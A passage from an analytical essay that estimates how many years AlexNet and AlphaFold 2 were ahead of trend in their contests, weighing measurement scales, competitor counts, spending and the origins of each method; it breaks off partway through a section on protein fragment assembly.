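Whether the first AlphaFold belongs in the baseline depends on what we want to measure. It belongs there for that outsider, since its result was public. But both programs came from the same laboratory, so to measure how far one newcomer moved a crowded field from its former course, we should count both wins together and start from CASP12. By that measure, the laboratory moved the field five to seven years ahead over two contests, and the first win was a visible warning of the second.

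### Ceilings, scales and the difficulty of the targets

These estimates all use raw GDT_TS, which can't register a very large jump from where the field stood in 2018. The bent line rises by 23 points in four years, or 5.75 points a year. A program that scored a perfect 100 on every hard target in 2020 would have been less than five years ahead of that line. Kryshtafovych and colleagues estimate that the practical ceiling is lower, at about 90. Later contests fit such a ceiling, since *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the overview of CASP16, found almost no further improvement by 2024.

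To account for the ceiling, we can look at how much error remains, as AI Impacts did for ImageNet. AlphaFold 2's average of 84.6 was 15.4 points short of 100, while the best models of 2018 were 38 points short. Extending the bent line back to 2016 gives a score of about 50, which is about 50 points short.

On the logarithmic scale, AlphaFold 2 was then about five years ahead of the trend ending at CASP13, instead of two, and on the reciprocal scale it was about eleven. If AlQuraishi averaged the last three gains when he drew the line, the 2016 score was nearer 46, and the leads on the raw, logarithmic and reciprocal scales fall to about 1, 3 and 8 years.

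We could also measure the remaining distance to 90 instead of 100, since 90 is roughly what a perfect method would score. This raises AlphaFold 2's lead on the reciprocal scale to about 27 years. But the formula breaks down near 90. A program that averaged exactly 90 would be infinitely far ahead, and fourteen of AlphaFold 2's first-choice models for the hard targets scored above 90. The choice of limit matters much less for ImageNet. If we take the practised human's error of 5.1% as the lowest possible, AlexNet's lead is about 4.5 years on the logarithmic scale and 7 on the reciprocal scale, up from 4 and 6.

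The right scale depends on how hard the last points are to get, and people in the field thought they were very hard. AlQuraishi wrote after CASP14 that he hadn't expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s. By that standard, AlphaFold 2 came at least seven years early. This is weaker evidence than a trend, because he hadn't published that expectation beforehand. He had published the forecast of about 85 by 2022, which AlphaFold 2 beat by two years. Still, the two forecasts suggest he expected progress from 85 to above 90 to take several more years, which favours a scale that gives extra weight to progress near the ceiling.

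CASP uses new proteins each time, so changes in target difficulty could also produce a false trend. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the average difficulty of free-modelling targets differed very little across CASP11, CASP12 and CASP13. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group reports that the assessors judged the CASP14 targets the most difficult yet, because known structures resembled them less than in earlier rounds. If anything, AlphaFold 2's score therefore understates its gain.

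The scores also miss some of the progress because of how assessors split proteins. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* explains that assessors decide whether to split a protein partly by whether any group placed two parts of it correctly relative to each other. As programs get better at this, assessors leave more proteins in one piece, so the pieces being scored become larger and harder.

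The experiments also lowered AlphaFold 2's average. Three targets had very low scores. Laboratories had determined two of the structures by nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures proteins in solution. One of these proteins moves around, so it has no single correct shape. For the other, the best predictions fit the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure does. The third target is part of a bacterial flagellum and takes its shape from the neighbouring parts, but the contestants didn't know what those parts were.

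### Lead over rivals and lead over trend

In both contests, the winner beat its rivals by more than it beat the trend, because the rivals fell short of the trend. If the best ILSVRC error had kept falling by 2.4 points a year, it would have been 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error was 7.0 points below that and the Tokyo team's was 2.8 points above it, which gives AlexNet's margin of 9.8 points.

For CASP14, the bent line gives a score of 73.5 on hard targets. AlphaFold 2 scored 11.1 points above the line, and the best models from all other groups scored 7.0 points below it, a margin of 18.1 points.

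AlexNet's rivals may have stopped improving, though, while AlphaFold 2's were still improving quickly. The other ImageNet teams made no measurable progress in 2012. The other CASP groups rose from 62, a figure that included the first AlphaFold's models, to 66.5 without DeepMind's new program, and on harder proteins. Their progress looks slow only against a trend that DeepMind had made steeper two years earlier. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that even the automatic servers at CASP14 did about as well as the best of all groups at CASP13.

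### What holds under every choice

Under all of these choices, each program was ahead of the trend in its field. The lowest estimate of AlexNet's lead is a little under two years, which assumes that the field had been improving 50% faster than the scores suggest. The lowest for AlphaFold 2 is a little under one year, measured on raw GDT_TS against the first AlphaFold's pace. Each program also beat every rival by far more than chance in the selection of test items could explain.

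It is much less certain that either jump amounts to ten years of progress. AlexNet's jump reaches ten years only if we use the reciprocal scale and also assume that its rivals had stalled. AlphaFold 2's reaches ten years if we either include the flat decade in the trend or use the reciprocal scale. Most of the more cautious combinations of assumptions put both programs between two and seven years ahead. So neither is a clear counterexample to the few-competitors hypothesis, though on all but the lowest estimates, each jump is larger than a fast-moving field might produce by luck.

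The two jumps can't be reliably ranked by size either. The table compares each jump with the pace of the most recent gain in its contest, using AI Impacts' scores for AlexNet and the bent line for AlphaFold 2. It also gives each lead in rounds, because CASP's rounds are twice as far apart as ImageNet's.

| Scale | AlexNet, years ahead | AlphaFold 2, years ahead | AlexNet, rounds ahead | AlphaFold 2, rounds ahead |
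|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Logarithm of remaining error | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Reciprocal of remaining error | 6 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

AlexNet's jump was larger on all three scales when measured in rounds, but when measured in years, the order depends on the scale. AlexNet's lead in rounds is surprising, because AlQuraishi called the 2012 ImageNet result incremental compared with AlphaFold 2, which he likened to having the ImageNet accuracy of 2020 in 2012. His comparison makes more sense as a statement about how much of the problem each program left unsolved. AlexNet removed 36% of the previous best program's errors, and its error was still about three times that of a practised human. AlphaFold 2 removed about 59% of the remaining distance to a perfect score on the hardest proteins, and on many of them its remaining error was too small to measure reliably.

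## How many competitors there were, and what they spent

Judged by the number of teams, only CASP14 was crowded. It had 97 groups, while six teams entered the ILSVRC's classification task in 2012. But we can't tell from these counts how much the teams spent, or whether one spent far more than the rest. A hundred researchers could form fifty pairs, or one laboratory of sixty plus forty people working alone. The total payroll would be the same, but the laboratory could attempt projects that no pair could.

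### The entrants at ImageNet

The ILSVRC had fewer teams in 2012, when AlexNet won, than in its first year. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010* (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010) lists 35 entries from 11 teams. Russakovsky and colleagues list four teams in 2011 and six in 2012. The ImageNet (2012) results page shows 16 classification entries from those six teams, because a team could enter several versions of its program.

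Many more people signed up than competed. The organisers had over 150 registrations in 2010, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012) reports 107 in 2012. Some of these people may have built a program and not entered it because it did badly. The registration counts are weak evidence of this, since people had to register just to get the download links (ImageNet, 2011).

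Counting only able teams gives a different result. In the table, a team is able if its error was at most six percentage points above the best earlier result, or above the winner's score for 2010, which had no earlier result. The counts of people come from the names on the published team lists.

| Year | Teams in classification | People on those teams | Able teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 46 | 2 |
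| 2011 | 4 | 17 | 2 |
| 2012 | 6 | 24 | 5 |

Most of the 2010 entrants were never close to winning. The organisers' simple baseline program got 80% of the images wrong, and four of the eleven teams beat it by less than ten percentage points. By 2012 most of the weak teams had gone. The one entrant that fell well short in 2012, a joint team from the French institute INRIA and Xerox, was testing an unusual type of classifier and doesn't seem to have been trying to set a record. But the strongest team of 2010, from NEC and its university partners, didn't enter in 2011 or 2012. It had twelve people, more than any other team in these three years.

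AlexNet's able rivals also had fewer independent approaches than there were teams, since they all described their images with Fisher vectors, the technique behind Xerox's win in 2011. The Amsterdam team wrote that it was extending the previous winner's approach. Three of the rivals finished within a percentage point of each other, as one would expect of teams refining the same method.

So AlexNet had four able rivals, and the 2012 contest fell well short of the ten able teams needed to count as crowded by the standard set earlier. In 2013, 24 teams entered ILSVRC, more than in its first three years combined, and 18 of them entered the classification task.

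### The field around the contest

Many people worked on image recognition without entering the ILSVRC. The first contest page from ImageNet (2010) called the ILSVRC a "taster competition", and it was attached to an older contest, PASCAL VOC. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes that older contest, which ran every year from 2006 to 2012. In its classification task, programs had to determine whether a photograph contained any of twenty kinds of object, such as a bus, a cow or a potted plant. In other tasks, they had to locate the objects or trace their outlines.

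The field's size also shows in TRECVID, a yearly video search contest in which 39 groups completed the task of tagging clips by content in 2010 and 28 did in 2011 (TRECVID, 2011). The ILSVRC had four teams in 2011. A workshop on learning from very large image collections at CVPR (2011), a major computer vision conference, drew over 250 people. Other researchers had cited ImageNet more than 400 times by late 2012, according to Deng and colleagues.

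The size of the data probably kept many of these people out of the ILSVRC. PASCAL VOC had 19,737 images in 2010 and the ILSVRC had about 1.46 million, or 74 times as many. The methods of the time could need a lot of memory even for modest amounts of data. A team from Jena, which entered only a side contest on dog breeds in 2012, used 70 gigabytes of memory to train on 20,500 images.

This wider crowd counts if rivals make progress smooth by using up the easy improvements, because the ILSVRC teams took most of their techniques from the wider field. But if rivals make progress smooth by keeping a strong runner-up close behind the winner, only teams that could train on a million photographs matter, and there were very few of those. AlexNet is therefore a counterexample to the few-teams version of the hypothesis only if we count people who never entered the contest as part of the field.

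The evidence is similarly mixed on whether the measure had been neglected. Top-5 error had been a target for only two years. People had worked on related classification scores for longer, but not all of them thought those scores were important. Everingham and colleagues recall a suggestion, which they call rather extreme, that only locating objects matters and "classification is hardly relevant".

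### What AlexNet cost

AlexNet had three authors, and its final version took about a week to train on two NVIDIA graphics cards. High-end consumer cards cost roughly $500 each at the time, so the hardware for that run cost something like $1,000. This estimate excludes salaries and earlier experiments.

AlexNet's rivals could easily have afforded the same equipment, and the Amsterdam team had already used a graphics card for its winning localisation entry in 2011. Berg and colleagues' chart of training times for the 2010 entries goes up to 3,500 hours of processor time, while AlexNet's two graphics cards ran for about 340 hours between them. But a graphics card does far more arithmetic per hour than an ordinary processor, so AlexNet may well have used more computation in total.

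Total spending on image classification is harder to estimate, so this comparison uses the number of people instead. The 17 people on the 2011 teams lowered the record error rate by 2.4 percentage points. In Cotton-Barratt's model, where each doubling of total effort brings the same benefit, the next three people should lower it by at most 3/17 as much, or about 0.4 points, but AlexNet's team of three lowered it by 9.4 points.

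Headcounts are a crude measure of effort, since some of the people listed may have spent a year on their entry and others a week. The 2011 gain is also uncertain because the organisers changed the categories. But only an enormous error could close a gap of more than twenty times. Counting all the earlier work on hand-designed features would make AlexNet's gain even harder to explain by effort, although people had also spent years on neural networks before AlexNet.

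The winning team also did not account for most of the spending. The Toronto team had three of the 24 people in the 2012 classification task, as many as Amsterdam and fewer than Tokyo's seven. Two of the other teams included staff from Xerox, a large company. AlexNet was a cheap project that moved far ahead of a field in which others had already spent much more. It is therefore strong evidence against the version of the hypothesis in which large jumps happen in fields where little money has been spent.

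### The groups at CASP

Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that 97 groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods at CASP14, and that participation stayed at its earlier high level despite the pandemic. The groups submitted over 67,000 predictions, but that figure makes the competition look larger than it was. A method could submit five models for each of 68 targets, or 340 models, so 200 methods could produce 68,000 without unusual effort. Some groups worked mainly on other tasks, such as estimating a model's accuracy.

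In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups were working on structure prediction, with researchers "likely numbering in the (low) hundreds". They had worked on the problem for decades, and had spent many years trying to raise GDT_TS or a similar measure on free-modelling targets.

Far fewer groups had a realistic chance of winning. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi describes the top groups, especially David Baker's at the University of Washington and Yang Zhang's at the University of Michigan, as usually "neck and neck". He thought a new team able to compete with the best appeared perhaps once a decade. His list of people at least as qualified as himself to speak for the field includes eight outside DeepMind, some of whom had worked together. The list is incomplete because he included only people he knew. The number of able groups may have been closer to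 ten than to 97, which still meets the standard for a crowd.

But these groups didn't pool their work. Because CASP takes place every two years, AlQuraishi wrote, they tended to keep their discoveries secret until the results came out and then spend time rediscovering what others already knew. He thought that in 2018 Zhang's group and Jinbo Xu's together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled the first AlphaFold, but neither had the other's half of that knowledge. Such secrecy can keep the leading academic groups level with each other but well behind a team that combines what they know.

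Large companies were almost absent. Drug makers have an interest in protein structures, but according to AlQuraishi they had spent "virtually no resources" on predicting them. His evidence is his own contacts in the industry, and he warned readers that this part of his essay was a rant, so the claim may be too strong. The field had dozens of groups by his count but little funding relative to the value of a solution, and he asked how such an important problem could be "so badly neglected".

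### DeepMind's resources

AlQuraishi put DeepMind's team at about ten researchers in 2018. *AlphaFold 2*, the contest slides by Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2020), listed 30 authors, all but one at DeepMind, and marked 19 as equal contributors. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting, but the team had clearly grown.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 128 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, for several weeks. If that means three weeks, the training took about 190 times as much machine time as AlexNet's final run, on much faster machines. Google rented out such chips for around one or two dollars an hour, so an outsider might have paid roughly $100,000 for the same run. AlQuraishi called the amount of computing used for training a lot by academic standards but not surprising for the problem. He was more surprised by the "insane amount" DeepMind used to make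 predictions, which was between 5 and 40 graphics processors for hours or days on each protein.

A well-funded university group could perhaps have paid for one such training run, but it would have struggled to pay for the staff or the failed attempts that came before. AlQuraishi wrote that academic laboratories had almost no professional software engineers. At CASP13, for example, he discovered at the start of the prediction season that the contest's automatic checks rejected all his raw predictions. He also had to enter a program trained on data about two years old because he had no time to retrain it. His group later spent two years on an idea similar to one part of AlphaFold 2, and the computing it required slowed them down.

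DeepMind's staff could also give individual proteins a lot of attention. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein on which AlphaFold 2 did much better than its rivals, Jumper and colleagues added five related sequences by hand and tried extra versions of the program until one produced a high-confidence prediction.

A rough calculation shows how unevenly the field's resources were spread. Suppose 200 academics each cost $100,000 a year and 19 people at DeepMind each cost $300,000. These are guesses, and they leave out computing:

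| Estimated staff cost, 2018 to 2020 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All academic groups together | $40 million |
| Average academic group (of 97) | $0.4 million |
| DeepMind's team | $11.4 million |

On these guesses, DeepMind spent less than a third as much as all the academic groups combined, but nearly thirty times as much as the average one. Its closest rivals, Baker's and Zhang's groups, were larger than average, so DeepMind outspent them by a smaller factor.

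The same guesses help test the little-money version. If the academics had spent at this rate for only ten years, earlier spending would total $200 million, and Cotton-Barratt's formula would give DeepMind's project 8% of the benefit of a doubling. Even if DeepMind spent five times the estimate, the figure would be only a little over a third. AlphaFold 2 therefore seems to have achieved more than its cost would predict, which counts against this version. The evidence is less clear than for AlexNet because nobody outside DeepMind knows the true cost.

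AlQuraishi gave most of the credit for AlphaFold 2 to the particular people on the team and, after them, to the way DeepMind organised its work, so money may not have been the main advantage. DeepMind's researchers were experienced professionals with few administrative duties who all worked on one project, and 18 of them shared first authorship of the contest abstract. In a university, students and young researchers leave every few years and need papers of their own to get their next job. If a funding agency had divided DeepMind's budget among twenty academic groups, it might have got twenty more competent entries but none as good as AlphaFold 2.

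### When a large laboratory enters

Christiano has said that big jumps come when a large laboratory enters a field of small efforts. AlphaGo was the original example. Only a handful of researchers had worked on computer Go, which had no direct use beyond the game, before DeepMind put a well-funded team on it.

AlphaFold 2 fits this remark fairly well. DeepMind was again the entrant, and the groups it beat were mostly small. But Go was neglected in every sense, while hundreds of people had worked on structure prediction for decades. AlQuraishi drew this contrast in 2018, when he wrote "This is not Go". If the remark covers both cases, the total effort in a field matters less than the size of its largest team, and a hundred small groups do little to make a jump less likely.

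DeepMind's arrival explains the timing of the jump less well. A large laboratory should have its greatest effect when it first enters a field, and DeepMind entered at CASP13. AlQuraishi noted then that this could happen only once, and he wasn't sure that DeepMind's engineering would bring the same benefit again. Yet AlphaFold 2's gain at CASP14 was roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large as the first AlphaFold's.

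A defender of Christiano's remark could argue that DeepMind was still a new entrant in 2020, since its team had grown and two years may not be long enough for newcomers to show all they can do. This is plausible, but it makes the remark harder to test, because a jump several years after a laboratory entered the field would then count as an effect of its entry.

Three people built AlexNet. They entered a contest where bigger teams and corporate researchers were already competing, and won with equipment that any of their rivals could have bought. A forecaster who looked for one competitor much larger than the rest would have had good reason to watch DeepMind after 2018, but in 2012 would have watched Tokyo or Xerox instead of the AlexNet team.

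## Where AlexNet's approach came from

Someone judging the 2012 teams by their methods rather than their budgets might have picked Toronto to win. Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old, and by early 2012 they had set records in reading handwriting, recognizing traffic signs and labelling very small photographs. That July, the Toronto group published a record on ImageNet photographs too. But none of the other ILSVRC teams trained convolutional networks, and most computer vision researchers thought the approach had failed long ago.

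### The method that AlexNet beat

AlexNet's capable rivals all used roughly the same procedure, which the Oxford team describes in its entry on ImageNet's results page. The program first takes small patches of several sizes from all over the picture and calculates a SIFT descriptor for brightness and a separate descriptor for colour for each one.

It then compares these patches with a fixed set of typical patches, which it has worked out beforehand from training photographs. One typical patch might look like clear sky and another like short fur. For each of them, the program records how the picture's own patches of that kind differ from the typical one on average, and whether they vary more or less than usual. All these records together form the Fisher vector:

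length of Fisher vector = 2 × typical patches × measurements per patch

With 1,024 typical patches and 66 measurements per patch, the vector has about 135,000 numbers. Oxford used vectors of this length for each of its two descriptors. Finally, a linear classifier for each of the 1,000 categories computes a weighted total of these numbers, and the program gives the five categories with the highest totals as its answers.

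By 2012 the teams' refinements were bringing only small gains. Xerox's new way of training the classifier improved results by about 2% over the previous year's method. Tokyo's four entries combined features in different ways, but their errors all lay between 26.2% and 27.0%. Oxford added object detectors and another layer of classifiers, which lowered its error from 27.3% to 27.0%.

Longer vectors improved accuracy further but took more memory. Xerox entered one version with about 64,000 numbers per picture, which got 33.4% wrong, and another with about a million, which got 27.1% wrong. If the length explains the whole difference, each doubling removed 1.6 percentage points. At that rate, Xerox would have needed nearly seven more doublings, or about 100 million numbers per picture, to match AlexNet. Oxford's vectors were much shorter, but storing them for 1.2 million training photographs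 would still have taken over a terabyte without compression.

Results on the 2010 contest's photographs also suggest a slowdown. The organisers later released the labels for that year's test set, so researchers could keep using it. The best top-5 error was 28.2% in the contest, and Fisher vectors lowered this to 25.7% in 2011. That was still the best published figure when AlexNet reached 17.0%. These three results all use the same categories, which avoids one of the problems with the contest scores. From these results, AI Impacts' formula puts AlexNet about 2.5 to 5 years ahead of trend, slightly less than the three to six years calculated from the contests.

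### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet's designers described it in a 2012 conference paper. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reprints that paper with a new prologue.

The network has eight layers of weights, five convolutional and three fully connected. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values. The first layer has 96 filters. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels, so it has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by these weights and adds up the results. The total is large where the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. The filter then moves four pixels along and repeats the calculation, until it has covered the picture in a grid of 55 by 55 positions.

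Using the same filter at every position in the image greatly reduces the number of weights. The first layer produces 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 outputs from about 35,000 weights. If every output had its own 363 weights, this layer alone would have 105 million, more than the whole network has.

Later convolutional layers apply their filters to the outputs of earlier ones, which lets them respond to more complex patterns. After the first, second and fifth layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so an object can shift slightly without changing the result much. In the fully connected layers, every output of one layer feeds into every output of the next. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one per category, which the network converts into probabilities. The three fully connected layers hold about 96% of the network's 60 million weights.

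Between layers, the network replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone:

f(x) = max(0, x)

AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Earlier networks mostly used S-shaped functions such as tanh, which are nearly flat for large inputs. Where the function is flat, changing a weight hardly affects the output, so training adjusts the weight slowly. On a set of small images, a network with rectified linear units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh. Krizhevsky and colleagues considered these units the most important of the design's unusual features, and wrote that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks using the older functions.

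The network was too big for one graphics card, which had only 3 gigabytes of memory. The team therefore split the filters evenly between two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers to limit the time spent copying data.

A network this size can also memorise its training photographs and then do badly on new ones, which researchers call overfitting. A label that picks out one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. The team used two main defences:

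- It enlarged the training set artificially. Each time a photograph came up, the program cut a random 224-pixel square from a 256-pixel version, sometimes mirrored it, and shifted its colours slightly. The cropping and mirroring alone gave about 2,000 variants of each photograph.
- It used dropout, a technique that Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, had introduced that July. For each training image, the program switches off a random half of the units in the first two fully connected layers. A unit can't rely on any particular partner being there, so it has to learn something useful on its own.

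### What each part contributed

The team measured the effect of several of these parts by comparing the network with and without them. In the table, top-1 error is how often the program's single best guess is wrong. All figures are in percentage points, and all except the one for five networks were measured on the 2010 photographs.

| Change to the network | Top-1 error falls by | Top-5 error falls by |
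|---|---|---|
| Two graphics cards, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Normalisation, which damps a filter's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Pooling over overlapping neighbourhoods | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random colour shifts during training | over 1 | – |
| Averaging the answers for ten crops of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Averaging five networks | – | 1.8 |
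| Dropout, plus two large fully connected layers (July 2012 version) | 6.2 | – |

Most of these refinements lowered the error rate by only a point or two. The gains probably don't add up exactly, but if they did, a single network on one card, without normalisation, overlapping pooling or averaging over crops, would have had an error rate of about 22% in the 2012 contest. That is still four points lower than the Tokyo team's.

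Dropout made a bigger difference. On the 2010 photographs, Hinton and colleagues reported a top-1 error of 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best rival method, which used Fisher vectors, had an error of 45.7%, so the network went from slightly behind to clearly ahead. Dropout doesn't account for the whole improvement, because the version without it also lacked two large fully connected layers. With those layers and no dropout, the network overfitted badly.

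The number of layers mattered too. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about two percentage points, even though all five convolutional layers together hold only about 4% of the weights.

### From cheque readers to the lean years

Most of AlexNet's design was old. In 1980 the researcher Kunihiko Fukushima published the Neocognitron, a network that alternated filtering with pooling. He based it on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, trained similar networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how each weight contributed to the error.

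LeCun's networks worked well enough to sell. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes a claim that they at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many weights.

But the approach did poorly on larger, more complicated images, and many researchers moved on to methods with neater mathematics. A student who took an AI course at Princeton in 2008, and later wrote that history, came away thinking that neural networks had become a backwater. In the same building, Fei-Fei Li's team was assembling ImageNet with little thought of neural networks.

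Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in their prologue that most vision researchers at the time believed a vision system had to be carefully designed by hand. They also report that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group around 2012 on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

AlexNet's designers had an interest in remembering strong opposition, since it makes their win more impressive. One rejection is also weak evidence of opposition, because leading conferences reject most submissions. Li's testimony is harder to discount because she ran the contest and had no stake in neural networks. She writes in her memoir that she and most of her colleagues saw them as "a dusty artifact encased in glass and protected by velvet ropes."

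### Records outside the ILSVRC

Neural networks first made their comeback in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton's Toronto group trained one on Nvidia graphics cards to recognize speech, and the quality of the results surprised Hinton. According to Understanding AI, he told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy such cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, which the company didn't give him. By 2012 deep networks had beaten the older methods on several realistic speech tasks with large vocabularies. The approach also had some support from industry, as Google and Microsoft Research helped fund the group's work on dropout.

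Image recognition followed on a smaller scale. In February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reported record results on half a dozen image collections in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. Their laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, had already won contests in 2011 for reading traffic signs and Chinese handwriting. It trained several convolutional networks on graphics cards and averaged their predictions, as the AlexNet team later did.

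On handwritten digits their error was 0.23%, close to the roughly 0.2% that people get wrong. On traffic signs it was 0.54%, about half the human error and a third of the next best program's. Three other tests are more useful for comparison with ImageNet, because there was more error left to remove:

| Test | Best earlier error | Error of the Lugano networks | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
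| Chinese characters, scanned | 10.0% | 6.5% | 35% |
| Chinese characters, from recorded pen strokes | 7.6% | 5.6% | 26% |
| Small colour photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 11.2% | 39% |

AlexNet removed 36% of the previous ILSVRC winner's errors eight months later, which is well within this range.

The Chinese character dataset was also close to ImageNet in size, with about 939,000 labelled training examples in 3,755 categories, compared with 1.2 million in 1,000 categories for the ILSVRC. All the earlier methods on those characters had used hand-designed features, while the Lugano networks worked directly from the pixels. But each character was a grayscale image of only 48 by 48 pixels. An AlexNet input contains about 65 times as many numbers, and its subject may be partly hidden or surrounded by other objects. Many vision researchers regarded digits and tiny photographs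 as toy problems, so they had some reason to doubt that the results would carry over.

One early result did use ImageNet. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections at Google and Stanford. It first learned features from unlabelled frames of 10 million YouTube videos, then learned to sort ImageNet photographs into about 22,000 categories. It classified 15.8% of the photographs correctly, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best.

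This was weaker evidence than it sounds. The error rate fell from about 91% to 84%, a relative reduction of only 7%. The network also wasn't convolutional, since each position in the image had its own filters. Training took three days on 1,000 machines, so a university team could easily have concluded that neural networks needed a data centre.

The published work on learned image features before 2012 came from perhaps half a dozen main laboratories, including Hinton's in Toronto, LeCun's in New York, Schmidhuber's in Lugano and Andrew Ng's at Stanford. Hinton and colleagues credited the design of their image networks to "the joint efforts of many groups over many years." But very few groups were training networks on large photographs, and a clear counterexample to the rare-approach version of the hypothesis would need many groups doing so.

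### Photographs and graphics cards

A large convolutional network needs a lot of computation and a lot of labelled pictures, and researchers had neither for most of the approach's history. AlexNet's timing may therefore have had little to do with who was paying attention to convolutional networks.

Cireşan and colleagues estimated that an ordinary computer of 2011 was more than 60,000 times faster than one from the early 1990s, and that a graphics card gave a further speedup of 50 to 100 times. The combined speedup is at least three million times. AlexNet trained for about six days, so the same run would have taken tens of thousands of years on a computer from 1991.

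Labelled pictures were scarce too. Before ImageNet, most collections had only tens of thousands. Li's team calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label ImageNet's photographs. The team finished in about two years only because it could hire workers through Amazon's online marketplace.

AlexNet's results support this explanation. A single network trained on the contest's photographs had a top-5 error of 18.2%. A similar network with one extra layer, trained first on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million photographs, had an error of 16.6%. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) summed up the point as "More data = good" in their slides for the contest workshop, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

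Data and hardware explain very well why nobody built AlexNet in 2000, but less well why it appeared in 2012 rather than a year or two earlier, or why only one team built it. In April 2010, Li invited everyone on the project's mailing list to enter the challenge (*Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)*, 2010), and the organisers gave every team the same photographs. The graphics cards that AlexNet used had been on sale since late 2010.

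The lack of dropout explains part of the remaining delay. A team that tried a similar network without it in 2010 might have got a top-1 error near the 48.6% that the Toronto group later reported for such a network, just behind that year's winner at 47.2%. That would have encouraged a believer in neural networks, but it would hardly have persuaded a team with a good Fisher vector program to start again.

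Because the photographs were new, AlexNet's win may also have looked more sudden than the underlying progress was. If the ILSVRC had existed since 1995, convolutional networks would probably have started far behind the hand-designed methods, and researchers would have seen them catch up as computers became faster. Instead, the contest began shortly before convolutional networks took the lead, and there was no earlier record of either method on the same task.

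### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

No convolutional network seems to have entered the ILSVRC in 2010 or 2011. ImageNet's brief descriptions of the 2010 entries don't mention one. A team from Harbin, China, which came last, used a neural network only to shorten its lists of hand-designed features. MIT's team, "hminmax", was apparently named after HMAX, a model of the visual cortex that stacks filtering and pooling much as the Neocognitron does. Its best entry combined several kinds of features and got 54.4% wrong. Understanding AI describes Hinton's team in 2012 as the first to submit a deep neural network, which would rule out the 2011 entries too.

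Someone who followed only the contest therefore had no separate deep learning trend to extrapolate. The charts in Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* likewise show one or two deep learning entries in 2012 far above what looks like a ceiling for the older methods.

The second curve was visible on other tests, though. Suppose a forecaster in February 2012 had assumed that a convolutional network would remove the same share of errors on ImageNet as the Lugano networks had on Chinese characters and small photographs. Starting from the 2011 record of 25.8%, the forecaster would have predicted an error between 15.6% and 19.0%, a range that includes AlexNet's 16.4%.

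This forecast is much easier to make in hindsight. The forecaster would have had to believe that success on small, tidy pictures would carry over to large photographs, and that somebody would enter a convolutional network that year. But the forecast used only published numbers, and the inference it required was ordinary for anyone who took neural networks seriously.

The dropout paper of 3 July was a more direct warning because it included results on the 2010 contest photographs. Its neural network had a top-1 error of 42.4%, beating the Fisher vector record by 3.3 points, or 40% of AlexNet's eventual lead on those photographs. If top-5 error fell by the same amount, it was about 22%, while extending the earlier trend gives roughly 23%. A careful reader in July could have picked Toronto as the favourite, but would probably have expected a modest win.

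Both accounts of the jump are therefore partly right. A second curve was public by February 2012, but the teams at the ILSVRC don't seem to have been following it. I think this explains more of the surprise than any lack of evidence does.

What the rivals did that summer supports this, since none of the other five teams entered a neural network. The July paper described a network very similar to AlexNet, layer by layer. The network ran on publicly available software and took about four days to train on a single graphics card. ImageNet (2012) had released that year's training photographs on 16 June and eventually set the deadline at 30 September, so a team that read the paper when it came out had nearly three months to try the method. That isn't long to learn an unfamiliar technique, especially one that depends on many small choices in training, but the rules allowed several entries, so a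 team could have entered a rough version alongside its usual program.

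## Where AlphaFold 2's approach came from

None of AlexNet's rivals entered a neural network in 2012, but by 2018 deep learning had spread widely among the groups at CASP. AlphaFold 2 therefore beat a field that was already using neural networks, most of them convolutional like AlexNet.

### From fragments to contacts

Before deep learning, fragment assembly was one of the main ways to predict a protein's structure when no similar known structure was available as a template. The program takes short stretches of the new protein's sequence and finds known structures that contain similar stretches. It builds a chain from these pieces, swaps pieces at random, and tends to keep the swaps that improve an energy score. Rosetta, from David Baker's group, is the best-known example. Using fragments narrows the search a lot, but the number of combinations is still huge, and a slightly inaccurate energy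 score can give the wrong structure the best score.

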